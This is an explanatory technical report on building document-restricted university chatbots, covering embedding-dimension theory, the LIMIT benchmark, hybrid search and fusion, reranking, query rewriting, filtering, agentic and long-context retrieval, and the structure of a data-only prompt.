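
The same thing happens across programmes. Suppose forty programmes have English rules that differ only in the number of months, and the question does not name a programme. The search then ranks the forty chunks almost at random, so the top five include the right one about one time in eight. Naming the programme in the question helps only if the chunk also contains the name.

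*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes the same confusion in LIMIT, where a question about people who like iced tea can bring back people who like black tea. In a version without such look-alikes, built only from attributes that form a single token, the embedding models' recall at 10 rose from about 1% to 3%. Look-alikes therefore explain little of LIMIT's difficulty, but most of its attributes have nothing in common, whereas a set of university regulations consists mostly of look-alikes.

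Adding documents makes this worse, even if they are off topic. When S and colleagues merged a million web passages into SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20%. The established name for this effect is "drowning in documents". Each added text has a small chance of scoring higher than the right one by accident, and with a million of them a few will. An operator who adds ten years of campus news to a store of regulations takes that risk for very little benefit.

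### Students' words and official words

Embeddings work best when a student and a regulation use different words for the same thing, a match that keyword search would largely miss. Weller and colleagues tested this on a small version of LIMIT with 46 profiles. They replaced every attribute in the profiles with a synonym, so that "glasses" became "spectacles", and left the questions unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3 Embedding, one of the embedding models, fell by 38.9%.

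BM25 did worse than most of the embedding models after the change, but a 39% fall is still large for a swap of "glasses" and "spectacles". Official language often differs more than this from everyday speech. A student who wants to "skip the master's" may never have seen USP's term "direct doctorate", and a general embedding model's training data may not include the term in this sense. Local abbreviations and the names of internal systems are even harder to match, because a model is very unlikely to have learned that two names are related if only one university uses them.

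### Questions that need several documents

A question with two parts gets a single embedding that lies somewhere between them, so the nearest chunk may be one that is slightly about each. For example, answering "Will my scholarship arrive in time to pay for the English test?" requires the deadline for English and the scholarship payment dates. In the toy store, where three numbers represent language requirements, time limits and money, this question might be (2, 1, 2). The chunk with the English rule scores 0.74 and the one with the scholarship dates scores 0.71, but the chunk about courses taught in English, which touches on both language and money, scores 0.84 and ranks first.

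Similarity search does even worse on counting questions. If someone asks how many master's programmes set the deadline at 18 months, no chunk contains the answer, and the language model would need the rule of every programme. With 40 programmes and at most 20 chunks, the prompt contains at most half of the rules, and nothing in it indicates how many are missing. The model will often count only the rules in the prompt and give that number as the answer.

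However good the embeddings are, a search that returns $k$ chunks can reach a recall of at most $k$ divided by the number of relevant chunks. TREC-COVID, one of the collections that Wikum and colleagues used, has a median of 529 relevant documents per question, so ten results can cover at most about 2% of them. That collection is an extreme case, but a top-10 search can also return only some of the answers to ordinary requests such as "list all scholarships open to foreign students".

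### Relevance as a matrix

Better training might fix some of these failures. In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Weller and colleagues asked whether the failures result from a limit that is set by the length of the embeddings and that no training could remove.

Their starting point is a table with a row for every question and a column for every document. It has a 1 where the document is relevant and a 0 where it is not. Here is a small one for three chunks of a regulation:

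| Question | Deadlines | Accepted tests | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test must I pass, and by when? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Am I exempt, and if not, by when must I pass? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does my school test count, or does it exempt me? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each embedding were a single number. The search multiplies the question's number by each chunk's number, so if the question's number is positive, the chunks rank from largest to smallest, and if it is negative, the order reverses. The chunk with the middle number comes second in both cases. No question can therefore rank the chunks with the largest and smallest numbers as the top two, so one row of the table is impossible.

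With two numbers per embedding, all three rows work. Place the chunks at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let each question point directly away from the chunk it does not need. That chunk scores −1 and the other two score 0.5:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&-1\\0.5&-1&0.5\\-1&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a table of scores is the smallest number of entries per embedding with which dot products can produce that table. For $B$ it is 2. But a search does not need these exact scores, only high ones in the right places. This is what sign-rank captures. Write $A$ for the relevance table and let $M=2A-1$, which turns every 0 into −1 and keeps every 1. Then

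$$\text{rank}_\pm(M)=\min\{\text{rank}(B):\ \text{sign}(B_{ij})=M_{ij}\ \text{for all } i,j\}$$

The sign-rank is the lowest rank of any table whose entries are positive where the document is relevant to the query and negative where it is not. In a rank-1 table without zeros, any two rows have either the same signs in every column or opposite signs in every column. The rows here have the same signs in some columns and opposite signs in others, so the sign-rank is 2.

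The smallest dimension $d$ (the number of entries per embedding) that puts relevant documents first for every question satisfies

$$\text{rank}_\pm(M)-1\ \le\ d\ \le\ \text{rank}_\pm(M)$$

The difference of 1 arises because a search only needs to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones within each question's row, so the cutoff between them can differ from question to question. Shifting every cutoff to zero adds at most 1 to the rank.

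Two-dimensional embeddings limit which pairs of documents a search can return. If all embeddings have length 1, the documents lie on a circle, and the two nearest to any question are always neighbours on it. With 46 documents there are 1,035 possible pairs, of which at most 46 are neighbours. No question, however it is worded, could return any other pair as the top two.

The required dimension does not keep growing with the collection. Weller and colleagues note in an appendix that, by a 1985 result, a table with a row for every possible set of $k$ documents has a sign-rank of about $2k$, however many documents there are. The first version of their paper relied on sign-rank, but the ICLR version moved this argument to the appendix and replaced it with a different theorem.

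### Adding a gap between the scores

The newer theorem requires the relevant documents to win clearly. For every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, there must be a question that scores each of them at least $2\gamma$ higher than any other document. With all embeddings of length 1, this forces

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

To prove this, we compare two different sets, using a document that is only in the first and one that is only in the second. The first document must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than the second for the first set's question and at least $2\gamma$ lower for the second set's question, so the two question embeddings are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the question embeddings therefore don't overlap. They all fit into a ball of radius $1+\gamma$, and comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them.

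The number of dimensions required now depends on the size of the collection, but only logarithmically. Weller and colleagues take $\gamma=0.1$, a gap of 0.2, as roughly what models show in practice. For 10,000 documents, the theorem requires at least 33 dimensions if questions can ask for any 10 documents, 233 for any 100, and 1,354 for any 1,000. Embeddings in use have between a few hundred and about 4,000 dimensions.

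### The experiment with free vectors

Weller and colleagues tested the best case by removing language from the problem. They gave every document and every question its own list of numbers, and an optimiser adjusted these lists directly until each question's two documents ranked first. They reasoned that a real embedding model could only do worse, because it has to calculate its lists from text without access to the right answers. They added documents one at a time until the optimiser no longer reached 100%.

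With 4 dimensions this happened at 10 documents, with 10 dimensions at 36, with 32 at 296, and with 45, the largest they tried, at 626. A cubic curve fits the results closely:

$$n\approx -10.53+4.03d+0.052d^2+0.0037d^3$$

Extended far beyond the data, the fitted curve predicts a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings could not represent every pair of documents on the web. The sign-rank result weakens this argument because it guarantees a solution with about 5 dimensions for any number of documents, which means the optimiser failed to find solutions that exist.

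In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to the loss function, the formula that measures the optimiser's error. Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, the usual choice for text. With the sigmoid loss, which is common in models that match images with text, the optimiser succeeded with close to 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve therefore results from one way of training rather than from a geometric limit.

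### LIMIT and the people who like quokkas

LIMIT expresses the table of all pairs in plain language. A profile might read "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples", and the matching question is "Who likes Quokkas?" Real profiles list nearly fifty things. Weller and colleagues used 46 people because they form 1,035 pairs, enough for 1,000 questions that each have a different pair as the answer. They drew the attributes from a list of 1,850 and filled up the profiles at random. The other 49,954 people are only distractors, and the small version of LIMIT leaves them out.

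The recall of the models they tested, in percent, was:

| Model | Dimensions | Full LIMIT, first 2 results | Full LIMIT, first 100 | Small LIMIT, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 90.0 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 75.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 72.4 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 52.3 |
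| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 54.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | – | 23.1 | 54.8 | 97.6 |
| BM25 | – | 85.7 | 93.6 | 100.0 |

The last column overstates how well the search works, because picking 10 of the 46 profiles at random would give a recall of 22%. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the questions and all 46 profiles in one prompt.

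Longer embeddings did better in most cases, which Weller and colleagues take as a sign that dimension is the bottleneck. But their results also contain evidence against this, because free vectors with 12 dimensions can represent the small version of LIMIT perfectly, while models with up to 4,096 dimensions fail on it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, a survey from January 2026, nevertheless took LIMIT as support for "a fundamental representational ceiling".

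Another possible cause is that embedding models have never seen texts like these. Weller and colleagues rejected this explanation because training a model on similar profiles with other attributes raised its recall at 10 to only 2.8%. S and colleagues accept it, since training on a random part of the LIMIT data itself raised their score from about 1% to about 40%. Part of that gain may come from a shortcut. The right answers in LIMIT always come from the same 46 people, so a model that learned only to favour those 46 would reach about 22%. Wikum and colleagues also trained on some of LIMIT's own questions. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model got every training question right but reached only 6.8% on the others at a cutoff of two results, where the shortcut alone would give 4.3%.

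### The reply at ICML 2026

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) replied at the machine learning conference ICML with *ℝ^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*. They prove that an embedding dimension proportional to $k$ is enough to retrieve any set of up to $k$ documents, whatever the size of the collection. Dot products need at most $2k$ dimensions, and cosine similarity needs at most $2k+1$.

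The construction places the documents on a curve. For $k=2$, give each document a different number $t$ and the embedding $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. Suppose there are five documents with $t$ from 1 to 5, and a question needs documents 2 and 4. The expression $(t-2)^2(t-4)^2$ is zero for these two and positive for all others. Multiplied out, it is

$$t^4-12t^3+52t^2-96t+64$$

The question's embedding is (96, −52, 12, −1), which is the coefficients with their signs reversed. Its dot product with any document's embedding is 64 minus the value of the expression. Documents 2 and 4 score 64, document 3 scores 63, and documents 1 and 5 score 55. The same method can make any two documents score highest, however many documents there are, with only four dimensions.

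Documents 2 and 4 beat document 3 by only one point, and in a larger collection that margin is much smaller relative to the scores. If 5,000 documents are numbered in order and a question needs documents 2,500 and 2,502, those two score about 39 trillion points each, and document 2,501 scores one point less. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep only about seven digits, so the three scores would be indistinguishable. Weller and colleagues make the same objection, writing that such a construction needs infinite precision in general.

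Wang and colleagues then look at the case where the scores must differ by a fixed gap. For $n$ documents with embeddings of length 1, no dimension, however large, allows a gap wider than

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{k(n-1)(n-k)}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{k}$ in a large collection. A question that favours $k$ documents at once has to point towards their average, and the average of $k$ largely unrelated vectors of length 1 is only about $1/\sqrt{k}$ long.

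A gap of 0.2 is possible only up to about $k=25$. The ICLR figures of 233 dimensions for sets of 100 documents and 1,354 for sets of 1,000 are therefore minimums for a gap that cannot be achieved at those sizes. The requirement is too strict for embeddings of any length to meet.

Wang and colleagues also report that simple embedding baselines can overfit LIMIT and beat the published scores of single-vector models. A rough calculation shows how even an untrained embedding could do well. Suppose each of the 1,850 attributes has a random vector of length 1 with 4,096 entries, and a profile's embedding is the sum of the vectors for everything the person likes. The question about quokkas is embedded as the quokka vector. A profile with quokkas scores about 1, give or take 0.1 because of chance overlap with other attributes. A profile without them scores about 0, and the highest score among 50,000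 such profiles is about 0.46, so the right people come first almost every time. (With 512 entries, the highest would be about 1.3, and many searches would fail.) But this embedding doesn't capture the fact that "spectacles" and "glasses" mean the same thing. It is in effect keyword search, and would be useless for a student who writes "prove my English".

### What the two results imply together

Both theorems are correct. Wang and colleagues show that suitable vectors exist in few dimensions, while Weller and colleagues show that clear gaps between the scores require more. Weller and colleagues also show that trained models do badly on LIMIT, a task that people find trivial, but neither theorem explains that result by itself.

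Bangachev and colleagues show that a dimension of the order of $k\log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient for the widest possible gap, and so for the greatest robustness. For small $k$, going from ten thousand documents to a billion only slightly more than doubles this dimension. With only $2k+1$ dimensions, the gap they can guarantee for pairs among 5,000 documents is less than $10^{-16}$. Vectors with usable gaps therefore exist in dimensions that are practical for a real system, but not in the minimum of $2k+1$.

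Even when embeddings that would retrieve the right documents exist, evidence suggests that training often fails to find them. Wikum and colleagues kept the document embeddings of existing models fixed and used the right answer to each question to calculate the best possible question embedding. These embeddings reached over 95% recall on nearly all of their 20 datasets, while the question embeddings that the models produced rarely passed 50%.

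The 95% is not very impressive, because the ceiling is 100% even for randomly chosen document vectors if each question has one relevant document and all embeddings have length 1. A question embedding identical to the relevant document's would always rank that document first. The comparison does show that the difficulty lies in turning the wording of a question into an embedding close to the relevant document's, which is also where everyday failures occur.

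Wikum and colleagues also prove that this step can be hard in principle. In their artificial task, the documents a question should retrieve depend on whether it contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can send the search to completely different documents. A small neural network could represent the right mapping, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data, as common training methods roughly do, would need exponentially many measurements to do better than chance. They concede that the task is contrived and show that another method solves it quickly from individual examples. Course codes are slightly similar, because changing one digit should lead to entirely different documents.

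One vector per text may be the wrong format for some collections. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct a family of questions and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while using several vectors per text keeps the size manageable. On their benchmark, ANDOR, single-vector models did poorly and gained little from training, while multi-vector models did better and gained substantially.

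### How much the limit matters for a few thousand chunks

For an institution with 5,000 chunks, embedding dimension is very unlikely to cause failed searches. If every possible set of 10 chunks had to be retrievable with scores at least 0.2 above all other chunks, the ICLR theorem would require at least 30 dimensions. The pessimistic cubic curve gives about 100 dimensions for retrieving every possible pair. OpenAI's hosted store uses 256 by default. Students' questions also don't require every possible set, since the chunks needed to answer a question usually share a topic.

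The other part of the result, however, also applies to small collections. The models in the LIMIT tests had trouble with just 46 profiles. An institution would run into this problem with texts that list many unrelated things, such as staff pages with research interests. "Who supervises theses on glaciers?" is the same kind of question as the one about quokkas, and an embedding search over 300 staff pages may well miss the one professor who lists glaciers ninth. The problem is much less likely to affect regulations that the operator has split into single articles.

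When a university's system consistently retrieves only one of several relevant documents, two-part questions and old versions that crowd out other results are both far more likely causes than the geometric limit. Operators should therefore be careful with the advice quoted in VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, which treats this symptom as a clear sign of the limit.

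Near-identical rules and superseded versions are probably the most harmful of the everyday failures. The answer matches the retrieved text but gives the wrong deadline, so the student will not notice the error and a check against that text will not detect it. When the search misses a course code, the answer is more often about a visibly different course. Counting questions are rarer, but a top-$k$ search cannot answer them reliably with any embedding model.

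General rankings of embedding models do little to predict these failures. Weller and colleagues compared six models' scores on LIMIT with their scores on BEIR, a widely used collection of search benchmarks, and found no obvious correlation. Qwen3 Embedding had the highest BEIR score but the second-lowest recall on LIMIT, while Promptriever did best on LIMIT and second-worst on BEIR.

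## Improving retrieval, and what each change costs

An operator can prevent many failed searches without replacing the embedding model, through changes such as adding a second kind of search, re-sorting the results, rewriting the question, restricting what the search may return, or letting the language model search several times. If the collection is small, the operator can skip the search and put every document in the prompt. All of these changes take time or money, and most introduce new errors.

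### Hybrid search

Hybrid search runs a keyword search alongside the similarity search and merges their results. It mainly helps with course codes, form numbers and names, which embeddings tend to confuse.

BM25, the standard keyword method, looks for each word of the question in a chunk and adds up the matches. Rare words count for more, because "PHY4101" narrows a search far more than "course" does. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a match in a long chunk counts for less than the same match in a short one. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026), which describes a chatbot for aviation rules, gives the formula. With the usual settings for its two adjustable constants (1.2 and 0.75), a chunk's score is:

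$$\text{score}=\sum_{w}R_w\,\frac{2.2\,n_w}{n_w+0.3+0.9\,L}$$

The sum runs over the words $w$ of the question. $R_w$ is the word's rarity weight, $n_w$ is how often the word occurs in the chunk, and $L$ is the chunk's length divided by the average length. In a chunk of average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its rarity weight to the sum. Two occurrences add 1.375 times the weight and ten add 1.96 times, and the multiple always stays below 2.2. In a chunk of twice the average length, a single occurrence adds 0.71 times the weight.

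BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, so adding them to cosine similarities would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only each chunk's position in the two lists:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

Suppose one chunk ranks 1st by embeddings and 12th by keywords. Adding 60 to each rank and summing the reciprocals gives it a score of 1/61 + 1/72 ≈ 0.0303. Another chunk, ranked 4th by embeddings and 2nd by keywords, scores 1/64 + 1/62 ≈ 0.0318, so it moves ahead. Without the added 60, the scores would be 1.08 and 0.75, and the first chunk would win.

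*SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) states that when a chunk is missing from one list, that list adds nothing to its score. This can defeat the purpose of adding keyword search. If the right chunk for PHY4101 ranks first by keywords but is missing from the embedding results, it scores 0.0164 and ranks below a chunk that is 60th in both lists, which scores 0.0167.

The main alternative is to rescale the scores in each list to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, compared both methods on seven public collections. With a small embedding model and a weight of 70% for embeddings, the scores (nDCG@10) were:

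| Collection | BM25 | Embeddings | RRF | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| Financial questions | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| Nutrition and medicine | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| Arguments | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 |
| Scientific citations | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| Covid research | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
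| Duplicate questions | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 |

RRF beat embeddings alone only on the two collections where both searches were about equally good. On the other five, it gave the weaker search equal weight. Depending on the collection, RRF scored below embeddings alone on 15–33% of questions, and the weighted average did so on 8–21%. Yet Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain recommend RRF or offer it as their only option, according to Chauhan and Agarwal's September 2026 review of documentation.

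The harm to a chatbot is smaller than these figures suggest. The weighted average usually only reordered the relevant documents within the top ten, and it pushed some of them out on just 1–7% of questions. The order matters less if the software passes all ten results to the language model.

None of the seven collections consists of regulations. In each collection, keyword search was the only method that found anything relevant for at most 7% of the questions. That share is probably higher at a university where students ask about courses by code. An operator should run both searches separately on a sample of real questions before deciding how to merge the results. The software can also recognise course codes by their pattern and require an exact match, which avoids merging results for the questions that need it least.

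### Reranking with a second model

An embedding model processes each chunk before anyone asks a question. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match, so it can take account of details such as a "not" in the question. It has to run once for every pair, so operators use it only on the best few dozen results. Reranking 30 candidates adds 30 model runs to each question.

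Reranking does not reliably improve results. When Chauhan and Agarwal reranked 30 candidates per question, results improved for every search method on only three of the seven collections. On those three, reranking fixed 71–90% of the questions on which the weighted average had done worse than embeddings alone, but it made the weighted average do worse on other questions. Overall, the share of questions on which it did worse fell by a third on one collection and did not fall on the other two.

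After reranking, candidates from the weighted average scored almost the same as those from embeddings alone, except where the two searches were about equally strong. An operator who already uses a reranker may therefore gain little from hybrid search if embedding search is clearly the stronger of the two.

Reranking cannot recover a chunk that the search missed. It also does little to distinguish near-identical rules if the student doesn't name a programme, because the reranker has no more information than the embedding model had.

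### Rewriting the question

A student who has just read about the English deadline for master's students may type "and for doctorates?" The software usually embeds only the latest message, which mentions neither English nor deadlines, so the search returns passages about doctoral admission or thesis committees. In the toy example with three-number vectors, the follow-up would be (0, 0, 0) and would score 0 against every chunk.

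To fix this, the software has a language model turn the recent conversation into a question that makes sense on its own, such as "How long do doctoral students have to prove their English?", and searches with that question. The same step can replace everyday words with official ones, such as "skip the master's" with "direct doctorate", if the operator supplies a list of local terms. It can also split a two-part question into two searches. The college-application assistant in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* expands form fields similarly, turning a question about "GPA" into a search that also contains "grade point average".

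Rewriting the question adds a model call, which delays the search. The model may also introduce errors, such as dropping a "not" or wrongly "correcting" a course code. If a physics student asks on behalf of a friend in architecture, the rewritten question may still specify physics. The prompt for the final answer should therefore include the student's original words, so that the model might detect the mismatch.

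Some systems have the model write several versions of each question, then search with all of them and combine the results, a method called RAG-Fusion. Chauhan and Agarwal cite an industrial study in which reranking and shortening the list of results "largely neutralized" the method's gains in recall. A chatbot that holds conversations practically has to rewrite follow-up questions, but there is much less reason to rewrite questions that are already complete.

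### Weighting and filtering by source, date and audience

A forum post about a deadline can match a question better than the regulation that sets the deadline, so the college-application assistant adjusts search scores to rank official pages above curated question-and-answer entries, and those above forum posts. It also keeps a separate index for each kind of source, searching the official one first and moving to the next only if it finds no high-confidence match. Answers from forums come with a disclaimer.

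The assistant also adjusts scores by recency. Suppose a chunk from the 2022 physics regulation scores 0.90 and one from its 2026 replacement scores 0.89. Multiplying the older chunk's score by 0.95 lowers it to 0.855, so the current rule ranks first. But the same penalty could rank a 2019 rule that is still in force below last week's campus news. The assistant also stores only the crawl date, which does not show how old a rule is.

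A weight only makes the wrong document less likely to appear, whereas a filter excludes it. *CHSR-RRF* (Ateya, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on study material for Cameroon's secondary school exams, where the same topic often appears at two levels. In an unfiltered hybrid search, 76% of the results came from the wrong subject or level or otherwise fell outside the student's syllabus. Filtering by subject and level before the search reduced this to 17%. It also cut the time per question from 15.8 to 2.4 seconds, presumably because the search covered far fewer chunks. Adjusting the scores of the remaining results by metadata, such as document type and reliability, brought no significant further gain.

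Applying the same filter after the search left no useful results. Ateya and colleagues explain that the filter removed most of the results and nothing replaced them. That can't be the whole explanation, because about a quarter of the unfiltered results were within scope, so roughly two of every eight should have remained. The filter may have removed those too because their labels were missing or wrong.

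The test had only 61 questions, and even with the filter, the first eight results contained about 4% of the relevant chunks. The test is good evidence that filters keep wrong material out, but weak evidence that they help find the right material.

A filter also needs information that students often leave out. An automatic check of all 126 exam questions found that only 36% stated a level. Students who ask about the English deadline seldom name their programme either, so the chatbot has to take it from the login or ask. Asking adds one message and is probably the easiest effective way to avoid confusing near-identical rules.

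### Searching curated answers first

If a chatbot stores questions together with their answers, it can answer a student by finding a stored question with similar wording. *URAG* (Nguyen and Quan, 2025) describes an admissions chatbot at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology that works this way. It first compares the student's question with the stored questions. If the best cosine similarity is at least 0.9, the chatbot returns the stored answer word for word, without using a language model. Otherwise it searches the documents, keeps up to two chunks that score at least 0.8, and has a language model write the answer.

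On 500 questions from high school students, the chatbot answered 62.8% correctly with a small Vietnamese language model. GPT-4o with web search answered 54.4% correctly, and two other commercial chatbots of the time did worse. These results don't show how much the stored answers contributed, because the chatbot also had 300 selected university documents and Nguyen and Quan did not test it without the stored answers. Stored answers were slightly more accurate than answers from documents, but they cover common questions, which are probably easier.

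Many of the pairs are not really curated. A language model generates them from the documents and then paraphrases each one, with about 20 variations on average. If a generated answer is wrong, every student who asks something similar gets the same wrong answer. Staff should check at least the pairs about deadlines, fees and requirements, and check them again when a rule changes. (URAG links each pair to its source text, which makes this easier.)

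Questions with opposite meanings can also pass the threshold. "Which students have to prove their English?" and "Which students do not have to prove their English?" could easily score above 0.9 against each other. The student would then receive the opposite of the right answer, with no language model step that might catch the error. An operator can reduce this risk by passing the stored pair to the model as one more passage, but this requires a model call.

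If neither of URAG's searches finds anything above its threshold, the language model answers from what it learned in training, and the software adds a warning. A chatbot restricted to supplied documents should decline to answer instead.

### Letting the model search repeatedly

A single search often finds only some of the facts needed to answer a question. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, using questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The first ten results contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

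In agentic retrieval, the language model writes a search, reads the results, and then either answers or searches again. It could look up the scholarship dates and then the English deadline. It could also find exceptions that a similarity search misses. After reading that the English rule is V.1, it can search for "V.1" and find an exemption that never mentions English.

The second example works best if the model can require an exact match. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes LogicalRAG, a system that uses no embeddings. The model writes queries with AND, OR and NOT, and can put phrases in quotation marks. The software looks the words up in an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. BM25 ranks only the passages that meet the query's conditions. When asked about a composer born on 4 March 1678, the model searched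 for passages containing all the words of "born 4 March 1678" and found Vivaldi.

The comparison system used the same search loop as LogicalRAG, with up to eight rounds, but its model wrote queries as ordinary sentences for a hybrid search with RRF. On a large Wikipedia collection, LogicalRAG answered 71.7% of questions correctly and the hybrid system 71.6%. On smaller collections, the hybrid system was ahead, with 80.7% against 78.4%. LogicalRAG's index took 1.3 hours to build, while the hybrid system's took 52 hours.

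Zeng and colleagues then removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets, so that the right response was to decline. The average shares were:

| Response | Hybrid search | LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 0.767 | 0.828 |
| Wrong answer without support | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Correct answer despite the missing passages | 0.105 | 0.090 |

The correct answers in the last row also matter for a restricted chatbot, because they too are grounding violations unless some other passage happened to support them. The two rows add up to about 23% for hybrid search and 17% for LogicalRAG, so LogicalRAG helps, but most of the problem remains.

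Exact search can help a model decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. Suppose the store has no language rule for architecture. A similarity search still returns the ten closest passages, which might include the English rules for physics and computer science and some other rules for architecture. These results look much like those of a successful search, and a model can easily put an answer together from them. An exact search for passages with both "architecture" and "language" returns nothing, which shows that no passage contains both words. The model can then try "proficiency", "English" or "certificate" in place of "language". If every search returns nothing, the model has fairly good evidence that the rule is missing.

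An empty search result shows only that the search terms are absent. If a regulation uses the phrase "demonstrate proficiency" and the model searches only for "prove" and "English", it may treat the rule as missing and wrongly decline to answer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the better refusals to the clear signal from failed searches, but they did not test that explanation separately. Their questions were also about Wikipedia, where names are more consistent than the terms in university regulations.

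Repeated search is slow and fairly expensive. Both systems averaged between three and four searches per question, and each search requires another model call with a longer prompt, because earlier results stay in it. Exact search also depends on a capable model. With the smallest model tested (4 billion parameters), LogicalRAG was three percentage points behind the hybrid system.

### Putting whole documents in the prompt

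If all the documents fit into one prompt, the operator needs no chunks, embeddings or vector store. There is no search step that could miss the relevant rule, and counting questions become possible because the prompt contains every programme's deadline. The model still has to find the right passage in a very long text, and it has to process that text again for every question.

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared the two approaches on 162 questions about the safe use of three factory machines. They either put all three manuals in the prompt or retrieved passages from them. The averages for two small OpenAI models were:

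| | Whole manuals | Similarity search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 65.4% | 60.8% |
| Input tokens per question | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 | $0.0046 |
| Average time | 4.7 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 5.1 seconds |

The long prompts cost 26 times as much as similarity search, but they were no slower. At 10,000 questions a year, they would cost about $1,180 instead of $45 and give roughly 770 more correct answers. Each additional correct answer would cost about $1.50, which is less than a university would pay for staff to sort out a missed deadline. These figures assume the full price for every token, but many providers charge less when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, so a busy chatbot could cost considerably less.

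Banerjee and colleagues found a similar advantage with larger models. Each question concerned one of eleven research papers and identified it only by an author's name or a few words of its title. With all eleven papers in the prompt, five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. With three retrieved paragraphs, the best scores were between 0.51 and 0.57. The models also declined 24–40% of the answerable questions when using retrieval, compared with 13–18% when using the long prompts. The exact gap means little because the test retrieved so few paragraphs and had only 38 answerable questions. Adding the paper's title, abstract and section headings to the retrieved paragraphs improved the scores of four of the five models, which suggests that part of the problem was missing context.

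Earlier results were mixed. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites findings that GPT-4 did better with entire documents than with retrieval on several benchmarks, and that retrieved passages could work better than the full text if they stayed in their original order. Sorting the chunks by their position in the document adds almost no work, so it is worth trying in any system. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long prompts suit questions whose evidence is spread across many documents, while retrieval suits those that depend on a few passages.

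An operator can also choose between retrieval and the full text for each question. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to retrieve first and read the full text only when necessary. In *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), a language model chooses before any search, and is told to prefer the full document only if it fits in the context window and the question requires reading across sections. This saves money, but wrongly choosing retrieval brings back the failures of an ordinary search.

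### Choosing for three sizes of collection

These studies give no firm cut-offs, but prompt limits and prices suggest rough ones. If the documents total no more than about 250,000 tokens, or 175,000 words, an operator should start by putting them all in the prompt. The three machine manuals are about that size, and the rules of a single department would probably fit. The operator must still leave out superseded versions and documents that the student may not see. A vector store becomes worth the trouble if there are enough questions for the cost per answer to matter.

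The regulations of a whole university might come to a few million tokens, or several thousand chunks, which is too much for one prompt, though each regulation fits on its own. The chatbot can establish the student's programme and year of entry, then load the general regulations and the right version of the programme's rules in full. Hamilton and colleagues suggest the same approach for machine manuals but have not tested it. Questions that aren't about a particular programme still need a search, preferably hybrid, with rewriting for follow-up questions. It would also be sensible to add checked answers to the most common questions about deadlines and fees.

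With hundreds of thousands of chunks, as from a crawl of every university web page, each question needs a search. Filters should come first, because they make the search faster and more accurate. A reranker is worth testing at this size, and repeated search can be reserved for questions that the first search leaves unanswered. The operator should also consider whether all the pages belong in one store. Keeping campus news in a separate store, for example, makes the regulations easier to search and takes almost no extra work.

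## What the instruction to use only the documents does

After the search returns its passages, a restricted chatbot differs from a general chatbot with documents attached only in the wording of its prompt.

### The parts of a data-only prompt

A data-only prompt typically has six parts. For the English question, a short specimen could look like this:

| Part | Specimen text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
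| Role | You answer questions about this university's graduate regulations. | Sets the topic and tone, and makes chat about other subjects less likely |
| Restriction | Use only the passages below. Do not add anything you know from elsewhere, even if you are sure of it. | Makes the passages the only permitted source |
| Rule for declining | If the passages do not support an answer, reply only: "I could not find this in the regulations. Please ask the graduate office." | Gives the model something to write other than a guess |
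| Citation format | After each sentence, give the number of every passage it relies on. | Lets the student check the answer |
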